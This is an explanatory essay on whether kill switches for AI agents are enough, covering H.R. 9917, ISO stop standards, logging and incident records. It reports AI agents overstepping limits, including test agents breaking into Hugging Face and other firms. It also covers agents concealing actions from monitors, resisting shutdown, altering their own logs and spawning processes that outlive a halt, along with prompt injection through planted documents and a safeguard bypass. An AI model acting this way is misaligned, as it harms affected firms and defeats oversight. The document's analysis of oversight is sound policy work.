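# Whether an off-switch is enough to keep advanced AI safe, and what monitoring and incident records would add

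## What it means to stop, watch and record an AI system

An off-switch for an AI system is any mechanism that lets people halt the system quickly. The debate over whether advanced AI needs one mostly concerns agents, which are AI systems that carry out many-step tasks by acting on other software, with little human involvement. For example, a wholesaler might use an agent to read suppliers' invoices, update supplier records and schedule payments. If an accountant notices an odd payment at 14:07 and successfully halts the agent, someone at the firm must still work out what the agent did before then, whether anything it started is still under way, and whether it should be allowed to run again the next day.

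### How an agent acts

The part of an agent that people usually call "the AI" is a language model, which only produces text. "The model never runs anything on its own", according to Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works*. A separate, ordinary program carries out actions for it. The program sends the model the user's instruction and a list of available tools, such as a search of the supplier database or a payment form. The model replies with either a final answer or a structured request, which gives a tool's name and the values to fill in. The program carries out the request, then sends the model the whole exchange so far, including the result. This repeats until the model replies without a request.

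Anthropic runs this loop on its own servers for a few tools, including web search. One message from a customer's program can then trigger several searches before the program receives anything back, and the customer usually sees what ran only afterward.

The program can act on the world because it holds credentials, the passwords or digital keys that let it use an account or a service. In *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies halt dangerous technologies, Perez (2026) explains that a model instructed to send an email only produces a request, and the email goes out only if the program with the email account sends it. Output in which a model resists its own shutdown likewise has no effect unless a program acts on it. People can therefore halt the program by revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection, whatever the model produces. A deployed system usually has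 several such programs, so people can intervene in more than one place.

The effects of the agent's actions lie outside the agent. At the wholesaler, the bank now has the payment order, the supplier database has the new account number, and a stranger has a confirmation email. None of these depends on the agent any longer. A halted system leaves behind tasks already scheduled and instructions already sent, as Perez observes, and halting it undoes nothing it has already done. If the agent scheduled the odd payment for six o'clock, the money will still leave then, even if the agent has been halted.

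### Five tasks under one name

"Safety measure" is a loose term. It runs together at least five tasks, which fall at different moments and need different equipment.

| Task | At the wholesaler | What performs it |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing | The agent cannot change bank details without a person's approval | Narrow permissions, approval steps, testing before use |
| Detecting | Someone, or some software, notices a payment that does not fit | Monitoring |
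| Stopping | The accountant halts the agent at 14:07 | Off-switch |
| Reconstructing | The firm works out which records the agent changed, and why | Logs |
| Repairing | Staff cancel the payment, restore the old account number and replace the key | People with access to the affected systems |

The off-switch performs only one of the five, which is to prevent whatever the agent would have done next. It does nothing about what the agent has already done. Monitoring means watching a running system, through people or software, to detect behaviour that calls for intervention. Monitoring alone changes nothing, but a firm can also set its monitoring software to block a suspicious request before the program carries it out, so that it prevents as well as detects.

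Logs are automatic, time-ordered records of what a system received, produced and did. People use them mainly to reconstruct what happened, but also for much of their monitoring and to plan repairs. An incident report is an account of a harmful or dangerous event that someone sends to an authority or a shared body. It depends on a reconstruction of the event. Its main use is to prevent similar events elsewhere, and it does little for the firm that files it.

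The off-switch and the records don't repair any damage. If the wholesaler gets its money back, it is because somebody rings the bank in time. The standard advice in computer security for avoiding giving a system too much power is to grant the narrowest permissions the task requires and to have a human approve consequential actions. Perez notes that neither measure halts a system already running.

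### Necessary and sufficient

A safeguard is necessary if nobody can keep a system safe without it, and sufficient if it keeps the system safe on its own. Hardly anyone in the debate denies that being able to stop an AI system is useful, and many would call it necessary. People disagree about whether it is sufficient.

Whether an off-switch is enough depends as much on the setting as on the switch. Suppose an agent writes code on a sealed test machine with no network connection. Halting it and wiping the machine may well remove any danger, in which case a log would help people learn from the episode but make no one safer that day. The wholesaler's off-switch can be just as fast and reliable and still resolve far less, because the agent's effects lie outside the system that the switch controls.

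Records have to pass the same test, since even a flawless log of an agent that nobody could halt documents the loss without preventing it. So showing that an off-switch is not enough does not show that logs would fix the problem. A given case might instead need a narrower permission, or a bank that can recall a payment.

### The emergency stop in engineering

The idea of an AI off-switch comes from industrial safety. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a briefing for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, defines a kill switch as a means of rapidly shutting down processes that people believe are contributing to a harmful event in progress. Refineries, chemical plants and most factory machinery already have such systems. The rules for factory machinery are precise enough to compare with what lawmakers now want for AI.

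The international standards body ISO (1996) defined an emergency stop as a function that a single human action triggers. The current edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), keeps this definition and sets conditions for the function. It must always be available, and it must override every other operation of the machine without impairing protective functions, such as releasing trapped people or suppressing fire. Once triggered, the stop stays in force until a person deliberately resets it, and the reset must not start the machine. The operating instructions must also provide for an inspection before the reset.

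Stopping, inspecting and restarting a machine are separate steps, and the inspection must come before the restart. An engineer can examine a stalled press directly, but someone inspecting a halted AI agent has only the records its program kept and the current state of the bank accounts, databases and inboxes it accessed.

Under the ISO standard, an emergency stop is "a complementary protective measure", and designers may not use it as a substitute for guards and other safeguards. The standard also exempts machines whose risk an emergency stop would not reduce, so not every machine needs one. Leuze, a maker of industrial sensors, explains that the stop ranks below design changes and automatic protection because it works only if a person triggers it.

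ISO's rules also require designers to build a machine's stop so that the person at the button need not weigh the consequences of pressing it. This is possible because someone has already weighed them for each machine. With an AI system, whoever orders the stop has to weigh them. Feldgoise and colleagues list what that person may have to establish: where the incident originates, which intervention would halt it with the least disruption, who controls that intervention and how to reach them, and how to verify that it worked. Mark Nitzberg, who directs a centre for AI safety research at Berkeley, told Hall (2026), in the *Scientific American* article *What even is an AI kill switch?*, that a factory has one big switch for all its machines, whereas for AI the switch is "a little bit more of an aspiration than a reality".

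Engineers also distinguish ways of stopping. The standard IEC 60204-1, on the electrical equipment of machines, has three categories, which Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* sets out for the company's robot arms:

- Category 0 removes the power at once.
- Category 1 brings the machine to a halt in an orderly way and removes the power afterwards.
- Category 2 halts the machine and leaves the power on.

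According to wenglor's *Stop Category*, a page from another sensor maker, category 2 is only for changing between operating modes, never for responding to danger. For emergencies, ISO leaves the choice between categories 0 and 1 to a risk assessment, because the faster stop can be more dangerous. In Leuze's example, a vertical axis with no brake can drop under its own weight after the compressed air is shut off. Perez explains that the running process in a chemical plant keeps heat and pressure under control, so operators shut the plant down in a fixed order until it reaches a safe state. For an AI system, a safe state is one in which neither the halted system nor anything that depends on it does further harm.

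The categories apply loosely to agents. Revoking all of an agent's credentials in the middle of a task resembles category 0. It closes off those accounts and may leave work half done, such as a supplier record that no longer matches the payment. A stop closer to category 1 would let the program finish or reverse its current operation and cancel its scheduled actions before the credentials are revoked. The agent keeps its access while this happens, and the stop relies on a program that may be part of the problem. Pausing the agent while its credentials still work is category 2, which machine engineers rule out in an emergency.

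Shutting down an AI system suddenly can also destroy evidence. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) drew on 23 experts to work out what a report on a compromised agent should contain. It warns that text manipulated by an attacker may exist only briefly in the model's context (all the text available to the model at a given moment) and be gone after the incident. It recommends storing the full context in a tamper-resistant form.

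### What one log entry holds

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, describe an agent's activity log as a record of all its inputs and outputs, kept separately for the model and for each component of the surrounding program. It includes the model's written reasoning, the text that a model produces while working towards an answer. Timestamps and identifiers tie the pieces together. At the wholesaler, one entry might look like this:

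| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 14 October 2026, 13:52:08 (run 4471, step 23) |
| Model version | invoice-model 3.2, release of 2 October |
| Input | Text of an invoice from supplier 0318, with the line "our bank details have changed" |
| Output | Written reasoning: "New account on invoice. Update the record, then schedule payment." A tool request follows. |
| Tool call | Update supplier 0318; set account to number ending 7724 |
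| Credential used | Key "payables-write", issued to the agent and not to an employee |
| Result | Accepted; previous account number ended 1190 |

An investigator can tell from these few lines that the agent changed a bank account number fifteen minutes before the halt, and that the prompt for the change came from a supplier's document, not from the firm's staff. The entry also identifies the key to revoke and the old account number to restore, though the old number was included only because the program happened to record it. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping the state of a tool before, during and after an agent uses it, and this may be the most useful information for repair. The investigator would need other organisations' records to find out whether the invoice was genuine and whether the bank has paid.

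A single entry is rarely enough to explain an incident. The payment order would be in step 24, and Pustozerova and colleagues stress that an incident with an agent unfolds over a sequence of steps, where every component may perform as expected and the harm may come from how they interact. They also explain why the credential matters. An agent may act with a user's permissions or under its own identity, and unless the log shows which, nobody can tell whether a permission was badly assigned or the agent got round its access controls. The invented entry names the key without reproducing it, because a log full of working keys would be a target for theft.

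Ordinary practice may record much less. OpenTelemetry is an open project that publishes common field names so that records from different software fit together. Its *Gen AI* list, since moved to a separate repository, has fields for the model, the messages, the tool, its arguments and its result, but none for the credential. The project's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, which covers the record of each call to a model, makes the text of inputs and outputs "Opt-In" and warns that it probably contains sensitive information. A program that keeps the default therefore records which model it called and how much text went in and out, but not the text itself. Such a record would show the wholesaler that its agent was active at 13:52, but not what the invoice contained.

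An incident report deliberately contains less than a log. Ezell and colleagues propose that the report include the exact model version, a description of the tools and a redacted extract of the log, and that the developer keep the complete log for investigators who ask for it. An audit trail is a set of logs kept so that an outsider can later reconstruct events and check that nobody has altered the logs.

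EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft's 365 Copilot that could let hidden instructions in an email make the assistant reveal private data. Microsoft fixed it after researchers reported it. From the public advisories, Ezell and colleagues could tell what had happened, but not whether the model had mistaken the hidden commands for the user's own or had recognized that they weren't the user's and complied anyway. These faults have different remedies, and telling them apart would take the assistant's activity logs and written reasoning.

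In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By Perez's account, Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act that summer, and Hall reported that by mid-September a co-founder of Anthropic had also raised the idea of mandatory kill switches.

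## The case for making an off-switch the main safeguard

Hugging Face stopped the intrusion in July without knowing that OpenAI's agents were behind it. The main attraction of an off-switch is that it works even on a failure nobody has explained yet, whereas testing before release finds the failures that somebody thought to test for. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat and the lead sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, argued in a television interview that if a company finishes a model and then discovers that it could cause a catastrophe, the company or the government has to be able to shut it down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

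At 14:07, the wholesaler's accountant can halt the agent without knowing whether the invoice was forged, the model misread it, or a thief had the key. But she must know which agent to halt, which is easy in a firm with only one.

Stopping an agent also limits any loss that grows with time. An agent that sends a wrong payment of $5,000 every ten minutes costs the firm $30,000 if the firm stops it after an hour, and $540,000 if the firm stops it after eighteen hours. Stopping it early saves the same amount whatever caused the payments, even if no one had imagined the cause. It saves much less when a single action, such as publishing the customer database, does most of the damage.

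Supporters also compare the switch with the controls on other dangerous machinery. Refineries and factories already have emergency stops. In the press release that launched the bill (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026), Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, argued that cars can go fast only because they have brakes. His argument is partly commercial, since he expects developers who can monitor and halt their agents to release them sooner and win customers from rivals who can't. Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, wanted people to have both hands on the wheel "and a foot ready at the brake".

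These comparisons are good reasons to have a switch, but weaker reasons to make it the main safeguard. A driver brakes many times on a journey and watches the road throughout, and ISO treats a factory's emergency stop as a complement to guards. Lieu's comparison with crash testing fits his bill badly, because carmakers crash-test a design before they sell it, while he stressed that the bill would not slow companies down in building their models.

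The last argument is that only a legal duty ensures the switch exists before anyone needs it. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said that "no law guarantees" that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down, and praised the sponsors for acting before a crisis. An episode in June 2026 helps his case. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, the government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 model. The Commerce Department responded with export controls barring foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a second model, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month.

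A power designed for the purpose, with defined grounds and an appeal, would improve on that. But the episode also shows that Anthropic could already cut off all its users, though no law required it to keep that ability. For models that companies run on their own servers, a legal duty would mainly ensure that every large developer had the same ability and that the government could order its use.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

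Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill would give the Department of Homeland Security new powers over large AI developers, and the department's cybersecurity agency, CISA, would write the detailed rules.

The bill applies to a company that operates a covered AI system, offers that technology to others through an online service or something similar, and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. A system is covered if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

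These thresholds are a starting point, because CISA would have to update both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. They currently leave out a new developer whose powerful model has not yet earned much. Lieu has also said the bill does not affect open-weight models, which he called "a difficult problem". Anyone can download, modify and run these models on their own machines.

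Each covered company would have to maintain the technical ability to do four things:

- stop inference, which is the running of the model to produce output
- end users' access to the system
- suspend access for an account, user or pattern of use that the company or the department considers a risk
- shut the system down

The bill does not define "shut down", so it is unclear what the fourth ability adds to the first.

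CISA would also have to consider requiring a graduated set of measures to use when there is evidence of a credible risk of an incident. The mildest are slowing the model and limiting its computing power. Others are disabling one capability, suspending the whole system, and moving an operation that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. This last measure is the most like bringing a chemical plant to a safe state. The agency would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

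Lieu's office announced that the bill would "authorize and establish a graduated response framework" and would require developers to be able to throttle their systems. But the text only requires CISA to "consider" these measures, so the agency could decide against them and still comply. The binding rule is due within 90 days, while the agency's voluntary standards for shutting a system down are due within 180, so the rule could be issued three months before the guidance.

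Four kinds of event count as a covered incident:

- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario. One example is a system that gains unauthorized access to its own weights, the learned numbers that make up the model.

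Only the second requires any harm. The Secretary of Homeland Security may issue an order only after determining that a covered incident "has occurred", but an agent that has hidden an action from its monitors would be enough, before anyone is hurt. Carson described the bill as letting the government act on a "credible risk of catastrophic harm". That is broader than the text, which mentions credible risk only in connection with the graduated measures.

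Before issuing an order, the Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order must be proportionate to the incident and may include any of the four actions. The company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration and must obey in the meantime. If the Secretary does not decide within five days, the request fails. The company can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the date it was issued.

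Fines can reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. After 25 days of violating the emergency provisions, a company that only just meets the revenue threshold could owe as much as it earned from the technology in the previous year.

Frazier and Klaassen (2026) object in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers have left unclear who would use an off-switch, what it would turn off and when its use would be justified. H.R. 9917 is fairly exact about who could use it and when, but vaguer about what it would turn off. The bill has no provisions for restarting a system. An order has no expiry date, and nobody has to inspect the system before it runs again, although ISO's rules for factory machines provide for such an inspection.

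### The bill's provisions on records

Much of the bill is about finding out what happened. A company would have to report a covered incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. Once it received an order, it would have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the data a running system automatically records about its operation), notify users and operators, and confirm that it had carried out the order. The department would then have to verify this itself through an audit, telemetry, an on-site inspection or another forensic review. It could also subpoena documents and testimony.

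Lieu's office said the forensic records were included "so we actually learn from failures". Investigators could use the preserved weights to rerun the model under controlled conditions, and the telemetry might show what it did the first time. The sponsors would have had little reason to write these provisions if they had thought that stopping the model was enough.

The provisions are limited, however. A company must preserve evidence only once it is under an order. If it halts its own system promptly, the Secretary may see no need for an order, and the company would have to file a report but not keep the weights or the telemetry. The bill also does not specify what the report must contain or what telemetry a company must record. A company that logged only which model ran and how much text went in and out could comply by preserving those logs.

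The audit establishes whether the company obeyed the order, not what caused the incident. The bill also exempts non-public information in companies' submissions from freedom-of-information laws, and it creates no channel for passing lessons to other developers. It does not require anyone to monitor a system, although it treats hiding from a monitor as an incident.

### Incidents that begin in tests

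Under the bill, an event counts as a covered incident only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its flaws. This exclusion is awkward because the incidents that made the bill urgent arose in tests. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, which began in an internal evaluation and involved an unreleased OpenAI model. Models from Anthropic and Meta also hacked other companies during cybersecurity tests that summer.

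The department could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and that an agent inside another company's network has left any such environment. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that the whole episode was one structured test. If that argument succeeded, OpenAI would not have had to send the department a report, and the Secretary could not have ordered a stop. The duty to maintain the four abilities would still have applied to OpenAI's commercial models. It is uncertain whether the duty would have covered the unreleased one, since the bill focuses on technology that companies offer to others.

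Lieu's office said the bill "addresses the problems caused by these two recent incidents", meaning the Hugging Face breach and the export controls on Anthropic's models. The second incident also doesn't fit the definition easily. Researchers had found a way round a model's safeguards, but according to Roll Call, the model had not resisted being stopped, hidden anything or caused damage. It is therefore unclear whether either incident would have allowed the Secretary to act.

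It makes sense to exclude some tests from the definition of a covered incident. Developers provoke dangerous behaviour in tests on purpose, and learning that a model hides its actions is useful. If every such finding counted as a covered incident, companies would have to report it and might face an order, which would give them a reason to test less. Congress could keep that protection and still cover the Hugging Face breach by excluding only tests whose effects stay inside the test environment.

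### California and the Senate

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order on 18 September that seeks recommendations on updating the state's definition of a critical safety incident to include loss-of-control incidents such as the Hugging Face breach. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (2026), a group of experts was to advise within two months on this and three other possible changes to state law. Two concern independent verifiers, who would work inside AI companies' laboratories and check the safety documents that the companies must already file. The third is an off-switch for frontier models, the most capable ones.

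The order does not require anyone to build a switch. *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026) reports that, five days later, Newsom appointed four experts, including Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office. They were to consider a proposal for an independent organisation to verify on an ongoing basis that the switch works. H.R. 9917 has no equivalent, because its audit comes after a shutdown order, when a faulty switch would already have failed.

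Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, notes that the governor was reviving an idea from S.B. 1047, a bill he had vetoed in 2024. Before training a large model, developers would have had to be able to shut it down fully, which included halting the training. The bill would therefore have applied to models still in the laboratory, where H.R. 9917 is least clear. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by cost and size, regardless of their use, and could give the public a false sense of security. The same objection applies to H.R. 9917, which also uses a $100 million threshold.

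Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has proposed an AI Emergency Button Act, which would require anyone selling an advanced model in the United States to give it an off-switch. The company, rather than the government, would decide when to use it. On 16 September Kennedy asked for unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if a single senator objects. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. "Are doctors going to have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis?" he asked. Paul offered a bipartisan committee to study the risks instead, and Kennedy refused because another study could mean more delay.

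The thresholds in H.R. 9917 partly address Paul's objection, since a small firm selling prescription software would fall well below them. But if that software ran on a covered model, halting the model would also disable the software. The measure for moving dependent operations to a backup would help, if CISA chose to require it.

Even before the objection, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators did not expect Kennedy's bill, Bernie Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligence, or Josh Hawley's safety bill to advance. Feldgoise and colleagues also list Senate bill 5417, probably Kennedy's, and a House bill introduced by Representative Thomas Kean of New Jersey.

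### How much supporters claim

Few supporters claim that an off-switch makes AI safe, though their slogans about brakes could be read that way. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that campaigns on the risk of human extinction from AI, endorsed H.R. 9917 but added that "more work is needed". Carson called the bill "an important step". Broadband Breakfast reports that Lieu is drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure. The clearest overstatement comes from Lieu's office, which said that H.R. 9917 also addresses "any future incidents" in which a deployed model goes rogue.

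Most supporters argue that an off-switch should come first. It is simple to explain and popular. Lieu's office cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring one. Broader bills raise more disputes. The rival FRONTIER Act, for example, combines an emergency power with independent audits and incident reporting, but as introduced it would also stop states from adding certain obligations of their own.

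Lieu said on 9 November that his bill "can be done in a lame duck session", the weeks between an election and the start of the new Congress. At the end of the month, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. If it doesn't pass by the end of the session, he will have to introduce it again in January, when he takes up the fourth-highest post among House Democrats.

Putting the switch first makes sense if the other measures follow soon. Newsom's office noted in September that no federal law requires AI companies to report dangerous incidents. If Congress passed H.R. 9917 and nothing else, federal investigators would have to rely on the bill's 15-day report and whatever telemetry a company happened to keep.

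## The case that a stop without records leaves the danger unknown

Supporters of H.R. 9917 concentrate on getting a dangerous system to halt. Other writers worry more about the hours after the halt, when people must decide what to repair, whether to restart the system and who was at fault. Their case against relying on a stop alone comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. A stop ends an agent's future actions at the place where people apply it.
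2. It produces no list of what the agent has already done, the tasks it has scheduled, the copies or credentials it has left elsewhere, or the cause of the trouble.
3. Repairing the damage, restarting the system and assigning blame all depend on that list.
4. Without records, people have no other good way to draw up the list.
5. Therefore, a stop without records leaves those decisions to guesswork.

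The strongest of these claims is that a stop produces no such list, and the weakest is that only records can supply it. The word "guesswork" is slightly too strong.

### What a stop leaves behind

People readily accept that a stop prevents only the agent's later actions, but they disagree about how many of its earlier effects remain. Perez calls the effects that no halt undoes "the blind spot of stop", and some of them are in systems the firm itself owns. In one of his scenarios, an agent sells an investor's holdings faster than the investor can read the confirmations. Halting the agent ends the selling, but unwinding the trades already made is slow, expensive and never quite complete.

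An agent can also hand work to other agents. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy*, a commentary on a Berkeley risk-management standard, points out that an agent may have delegated tasks, distributed keys and started parallel processes before anyone halts it. As the commentary puts it, "Killing the parent does not recall the children." Somebody must know that these other agents and processes exist before they can be halted.

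Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a simple off-switch works if people can identify the danger in time, trace it to components they can reach, and interrupt those components without creating a greater hazard. They accept that these conditions often hold, for example when a model runs on known machines with clear boundaries. The conditions fail more easily when the model is one component of a larger process, because people can stop the model while the process continues.

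A developer that doesn't know what its system has done also has to stop it more crudely. Feldgoise and colleagues note that a company can deal with a malicious customer by blocking an address or restricting an account. Stopping an agent that has escaped from its test environment without its developer's knowledge may require several broader measures together, which need more coordination and may disrupt more bystanders.

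A well-designed stop could supply part of the missing list, because a program that cancels its scheduled tasks before it shuts down can also print them. But it can do this only if it has kept a record of them, so even this kind of stop depends on records.

An abrupt stop can destroy the text in a model's context, and Perez warns that cutting the power may also corrupt the logs. The Stanford commentary therefore favours a stop that also captures the system's state. Capturing it at the last moment delays the stop, and an agent that acts every two seconds will act another 30 times during a one-minute delay. A program that sends each log entry to a separate store as it runs avoids most of this delay, because almost nothing is left to save when someone presses the button.

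### What depends on the list

Repair depends most directly on the list, as in the case of the wholesaler's changed account number. Staff can sometimes manage without it by restoring an entire system from a backup, but this also erases any work employees have done since the backup, and it can't recall an email that has already been sent.

To restart a halted AI system safely, a firm needs to know what went wrong. After the government's export controls led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 in June, the company trained a classifier, a program that screens requests, to block the specific bypass that researchers had demonstrated. According to Perez, the government validated the remedy and access returned in stages. Anthropic could make this fix because someone had shown it exactly what was wrong. A firm that halts an agent without understanding the fault doesn't know what to fix, so it can only leave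 the agent off or run it again with the fault still there.

It is less clear that blame depends on the list. If an agent sends a customer's money to a thief, the customer may recover it from the firm without proving whether the model, the program or an intruder was at fault. The cause matters more when the firm tries to recover its loss from its software supplier or insurer. Gregory Falco of Johns Hopkins University said in Stanford HAI's *Should Self-driving Cars and Care-bots all Come with Black Box Recorders?* (2021) that when autonomous systems go wrong, "you get a lot of shoulder shrugs". He and his co-authors expected insurers and courts to press for better records, because both have to decide who pays.

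### An invented investigation

An example makes it easier to see how much each kind of record contributes. Every figure in it is invented.

A freight company gives an AI agent credentials for 40 systems. The agent starts work at 14:00 and has made 2,400 tool calls by 15:30, when an employee notices a strange outgoing email and halts the agent.

The company does not yet know any of the following. The agent used only 11 of the 40 systems. Of its 2,400 calls, 2,040 only read data, and the other 360 made changes on six systems. The changes were 310 edits to records, 38 messages, nine scheduled tasks and three new credentials. The agent did its job properly for the first 1,870 calls. On call 1,871 it opened a shipping document in which a thief had planted instructions, and it made 74 of the 360 changes after that. One of them scheduled a container for release to the wrong haulier at 18:00.

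Without a log, the investigators know only which 40 systems the agent could have used. If it takes six hours to compare one system with its last backup and ask its users about the differences, the search takes 240 hours of work, or three eight-hour days for a team of ten. They might find the container in time if they searched the scheduling software first, but they have no reason to start there.

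**With a log of calls only**, the investigators have the time of each call, the tool, the system and whether the call succeeded, but not the values the agent sent or received. They can set 29 systems aside immediately. They can find the nine scheduling calls by tool name, and at ten minutes each, one person can check them all by 17:00 and keep the container in the yard. Someone else can cancel the three new credentials. But the investigators still have to examine all 360 changes, which takes 60 hours, to tell the 74 bad ones from the 286 good ones, and they don't know why the agent made them.

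If the log also records inputs and reasoning, they can start from the strange email and work backwards. Reading all 2,400 entries at 30 seconds each would take 20 hours, so they search the log instead and find the planted instructions after three hours. The log also holds the old values, which cuts each repair to five minutes, so fixing the 74 bad changes takes a little over six hours.

| | No log | Calls only | Calls, inputs and reasoning |
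|---|---|---|---|
| Systems to search | 40 | 6 with changes, 5 that the agent only read | The same 11, with the values |
| Changes to review | Unknown | 360 | 74, plus a sample of the rest |
| Container due out at 18:00 | Found by luck | Found by 17:00 | Found by 17:00 |
| Keys to replace | All 40 | All 40, since the log omits what the agent sent out | Any that appear in outgoing text |
| Cause | Unknown | Unknown | Planted instructions at call 1,871 |
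| Working hours | 240 | 60 | About 9 |
| Basis for restarting | None | None | Change how the agent handles outside documents |

Of the two additions to the log, the list of calls is enough on its own to contain most of the damage, and it saves the container. But it helps very little in deciding whether to restart, which requires the inputs. A company that keeps only the cheaper list of calls may therefore clean up well after an incident and then suffer the same one again.

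The written reasoning matters least in this case, because the planted document and the sudden change in the agent's behaviour already point to the cause. It would matter more if the agent had gone wrong with no suspicious input, though a model's stated reasons are not conclusive evidence of why it acted.

### Other ways of finding out

The freight company could probably recover more than the "no log" column shows, because databases, banks and email services usually keep their own records. If the agent used credentials issued to it alone, the staff could collect those records from all 40 systems and rebuild something close to the list of calls. This would take longer than opening one file, and it would fail where the agent shared an account with employees or other software. Still, the premise that only records kept by the agent's own program can supply the list is too strong, at least for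 actions.

The premise is more persuasive for causes. The shipping company's database can record that the agent changed an entry at 15:12, but not the document the agent had just read in a different system. Only the program that assembled the model's input had all of that input in one place.

Investigators may not be able to learn what an agent did by running it again. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recording tool for agents, explains that a modern agent gathers its prompts from several places and calls models whose weights and routing change without notice. An engineer may find that the agent "worked yesterday" and fails today, with no way to replay yesterday's run. The paper lists four questions that follow every incident: what the agent did, whether anyone can trust the record, whether anyone can inspect or reproduce the run later, and what the run changed and affected. It calls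 these mostly unanswerable with conventional tools. That judgment may be biased, since the paper is presenting a new tool, but the difficulty with reruns is real. Preserving a model's weights, as H.R. 9917 would require after an order, solves only part of the problem, because a rerun also needs the original inputs.

Instead of guessing, the company could assume the worst and replace all 40 keys, restore every system to its state at 14:00 and write to everyone who might have received a message. Security teams sometimes choose to do this, and it needs no log of what the agent did. But it would throw away 286 good changes and 90 minutes of everybody else's work, and the cause would still be unknown. A stop without records therefore leaves people to choose between guessing and a precaution that can destroy a lot of good work. Little would be lost on a sealed test machine, but the argument becomes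 stronger with every system the agent can reach.

### The flight-recorder comparison

People who want better records for autonomous machines usually point to aviation. A commercial airliner carries a recorder that logs the state of its systems and the pilots' actions second by second. After a crash, investigators use the recording, with other evidence, to work out the cause.

Alan Winfield, a roboticist in Bristol, and Marina Jirotka, a computer scientist at Oxford, applied the idea to robots in *The case for an ethical black box* (2017). They proposed that every robot or autonomous system continuously record its sensor data and internal state, and argued that investigators would otherwise struggle to find out how and why a robot had caused an accident. Without such a record, Winfield said, it will be "more or less impossible to tell what happened" (quoted in Futurism's *Experts Want Robots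 to Have an “Ethical Black Box”*). *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the proposal into a draft open standard. Its recorder, either a device or a piece of software, stores what the robot sensed, how it moved and the decisions that controlled it. For an AI agent, which has no sensors or motors, the nearest equivalents are its inputs, tool calls and written reasoning.

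A larger group, including Falco, Shneiderman and Christopher Hart, a former chairman of the US National Transportation Safety Board, made the recorder part of a scheme for independent audits. Their paper, *Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021, called for a risk assessment before a system goes into use, an audit trail while it operates, and adherence to local rules. They expected each industry to decide what its recorders should hold. Medical devices, for example, would need to store every keypress with its time. Trading firms already record each trade for ordinary business reasons, but the paper suggests that they may need more information about how a machine helped to make the decision. The freight company's two logs differ in the same way.

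A log is of little use after a stop unless someone has the skill and authority to examine it. Falco and colleagues write that investigating an accident is a human process, in which people take testimony, gather physical evidence and interpret it alongside the recorded data. When they wrote, robotics had no standard recorder and no established procedure for investigations. They thought it needed both, along with investigating agencies that the public trusts.

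The comparison with aircraft fails in several places. Unlike an aircraft, an agent might be able to rewrite its records and have a goal that doing so would serve. It works by changing files and may hold a key to the system that stores its log. Perez therefore recommends keeping essential records beyond the agent's access, because the agent could alter any records it can edit before someone stops it.

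An AI agent's log also differs from a flight recorder in who controls it. According to *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026), people trust a flight recorder because parties other than the airline build it, seal it and control when it is opened. An agent's log is more like a logbook written by the crew. It may be honest and careful, but it is only as trustworthy as the company whose software produced it. The paper proposes adding a measurement from a hardware component that the operator did not build, to confirm which platform wrote the log. The log would still have to supply the context, such as who authorised an action and for what purpose.

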